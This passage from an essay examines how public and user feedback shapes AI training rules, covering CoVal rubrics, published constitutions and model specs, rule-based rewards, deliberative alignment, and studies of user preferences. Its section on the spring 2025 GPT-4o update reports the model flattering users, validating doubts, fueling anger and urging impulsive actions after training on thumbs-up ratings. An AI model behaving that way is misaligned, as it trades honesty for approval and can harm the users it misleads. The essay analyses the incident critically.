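In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the same participants' views into rubrics. Participants rated suggested criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. By contrast, people have little say over the standard for each case when models write the criteria, as they did for medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. After cleaning, the *CoVal* dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

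An answer's score depends on which criteria it meets. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average therefore has a weight of 12, while one that a single person adds and rates at 10 has a weight of 10. Wider support adds some weight, but not so much that an unusual suggestion stops mattering.

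The researchers tested the rubrics' scores on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged people's rankings, the scores matched the group's order for about 75% of pairs. Some of the improvement probably comes from averaging out individual noise and disagreement, so the rubrics predict the group's average rankings better than individual choices.

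Simplifying the rubrics removed some of the disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted answers to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also state that the rubrics represent those participants, not OpenAI, and are meant for studying models rather than as rules that OpenAI's models must follow.

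### Who writes the rules in use

The constitution Anthropic used for Claude in 2023 drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry practice on user safety and principles from other AI developers. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was its main author. Several colleagues contributed, and Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. In the new constitution, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgment. Anthropic says Claude also uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible answers.

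The change makes Anthropic's thinking easier to understand but the model's behavior harder to predict from the text. A reader can guess how a feedback model will apply a one-sentence instruction to choose the less harmful answer. But when a document requires judgment because values conflict, two careful readers can expect different answers to the same request.

OpenAI wrote the first draft of the Model Spec from documents it already used and its own experience, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Before the February 2025 version, it ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, as described in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the document guides training, evaluation and governance within the company and gives people outside it a reference point for criticizing the company's approach.

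Both companies let the public read their rules and object to them, but the companies don't have to act on what the public decides, and employees still have the final say. Being able to read the rules is quite useful even so, because a user who gets a strange answer can check whether the developer intended it, and a journalist can ask why a rule has changed. Neither was possible when the standard existed only in contractors' instructions.

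I think the strongest argument for AI feedback therefore holds for making the rules visible, but so far mostly fails for giving the public authority over them. Visibility doesn't strictly require AI labels either, because a company could publish the instructions it gives human labelers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. AI feedback adds a quicker way to test a change in the rules.

### From written rules to training signals

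Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI described rule-based rewards in 2024. Researchers break a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the training reward is

$$R(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained for helpfulness and $w_i$ is the weight of each statement. If refusing a dangerous request adds 2 points and judging the user subtracts 1, a plain refusal gets 2 points from the rules and a refusal with a lecture gets 1. The researchers fit the weights so that ideal answers for each kind of request score highest. They use a small set of human-labeled answers to check that the model recognizes the statements correctly.

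Convenience was part of OpenAI's motive, because human safety labels are expensive and go out of date when the policy changes. Human labelers had also filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. For requests about self-harm, a written rule came closer to what people needed than human labels did, because some labelers had favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

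Deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described later in 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies and writes an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with a judge model that scores answers against the policy.

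People do not write or label the answers in this method, so they influence it mainly through the policies and the choice of prompts. If the models misread a policy, they can repeat the mistake in thousands of training examples. The policies in these experiments covered particular kinds of request in more detail than the Model Spec does, so outsiders cannot check the whole standard by reading the Spec.

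### When users' ratings made ChatGPT flatter them

OpenAI's experience in spring 2025 is a warning against assuming that more direct human feedback would involve the public more closely than written rules do. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own account, the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a detailed explanation on May 2.

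The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It added that user ratings can favor more agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A candid answer scores 2.0 on the main reward and 0 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 1.6 and 1.0. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 1.6 to 1.48. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 1.36 to 1.2, even though it scores lower on the main reward.

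OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy before deployment, even though sycophancy was already against its Model Spec. The company released the update because of users' positive signals and later called this the wrong decision.

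These ratings were about as direct as human feedback gets, because users asked their own questions and judged the answers with no contractor or AI judge in between. But no standard required them to consider anything beyond whether they liked the answer. The best human evidence came from a few testers who had looked closely at the model, but the company gave more weight to a larger number of quick reactions.

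The incident shows that adding user feedback can contribute to a model its own developer considers worse, but not how often this happens or how much of the change came from the ratings rather than the other parts of the update. Public failures are also a biased sample, since companies rarely publish a detailed explanation when user feedback works well. OpenAI says a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reflected user feedback by reducing unnecessary caveats and dead ends, which may well have been an improvement. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports a favorable result, but it also covers a single case. Its one pair of models shows that a public constitution can work, but not how reliably it would work in another country or with a later model.

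### What people ask for when they can use their own words

A thumbs-up doesn't record why someone liked an answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (June 2026) examines preferences that people explained in their own words. It analyzes 1,500 responses from PRISM, whose participants came from 75 countries and described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave.

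Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while fewer than a quarter of people asked for any other single value. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some asked for sources, others for expert opinion, and a few for unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety rules should be. Many distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, but people can't express that distinction by choosing between two answers.

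These percentages measure what people thought to mention, so the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness may want it just as much. Sorting the responses also took judgment. When two people independently coded a tenth of them, their agreement was 0.49 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The first coder had seen a language model's results before coding the full set.

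Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that current methods must be failing to identify what people want, because models still make things up when users clearly want accuracy. I don't find this convincing, because a developer can know that users want accurate answers and still be unable to build a model that always gives them. Their findings about disagreement are stronger, and they apply to written rules as well as to comparisons. An instruction in a constitution to be truthful doesn't specify whose idea of truth the model should use. The people writing a constitution can at least include separate rules for defaults and special requests.

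### Learning from users' own comparisons

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that users know their own questions better than hired annotators do, and that using their choices avoids the cost of expert labelers. But nobody pays users to be careful, and a company can't easily make them answer test questions.

Cai and Li's solution is to take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer a share $\mu$ of the time, they assume that a given user picks it with probability

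$$P=\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully careful. If $\mu$ is 70%, a random clicker picks the stronger model half the time and a half-attentive user picks it 60% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices, and the company trains only on labels from attentive users.

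Suppose half of all users are fully attentive and the rest click at random. Someone who picks the stronger model 14 times out of 20 has an 84% chance of being attentive, compared with 15% for someone who picks it 10 times. The company can work this out without reading the conversations, but it needs an estimate of $\mu$, which Cai and Li suggest getting from a few dozen comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts.

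The filter can misclassify people with unusual taste as careless. A person who picks the weaker model 16 times out of 20, perhaps because its answers are shorter, has a consistent preference. But under the same assumptions, the formula gives that person about a 0.1% chance of being attentive, so the company would discard their labels. Filtering also wouldn't have solved the GPT-4o problem, because a careful user can sincerely prefer flattery.

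*Users as Annotators* tests its algorithm on simulated users with assumed patterns of attentiveness, such as a split between careful and casual users. The researchers therefore know who was paying attention and can check whether the algorithm identifies them. To learn whether real people behave this way, a company would have to ask some of its users to explain their choices, which would also reveal who was careless and who wanted something different.
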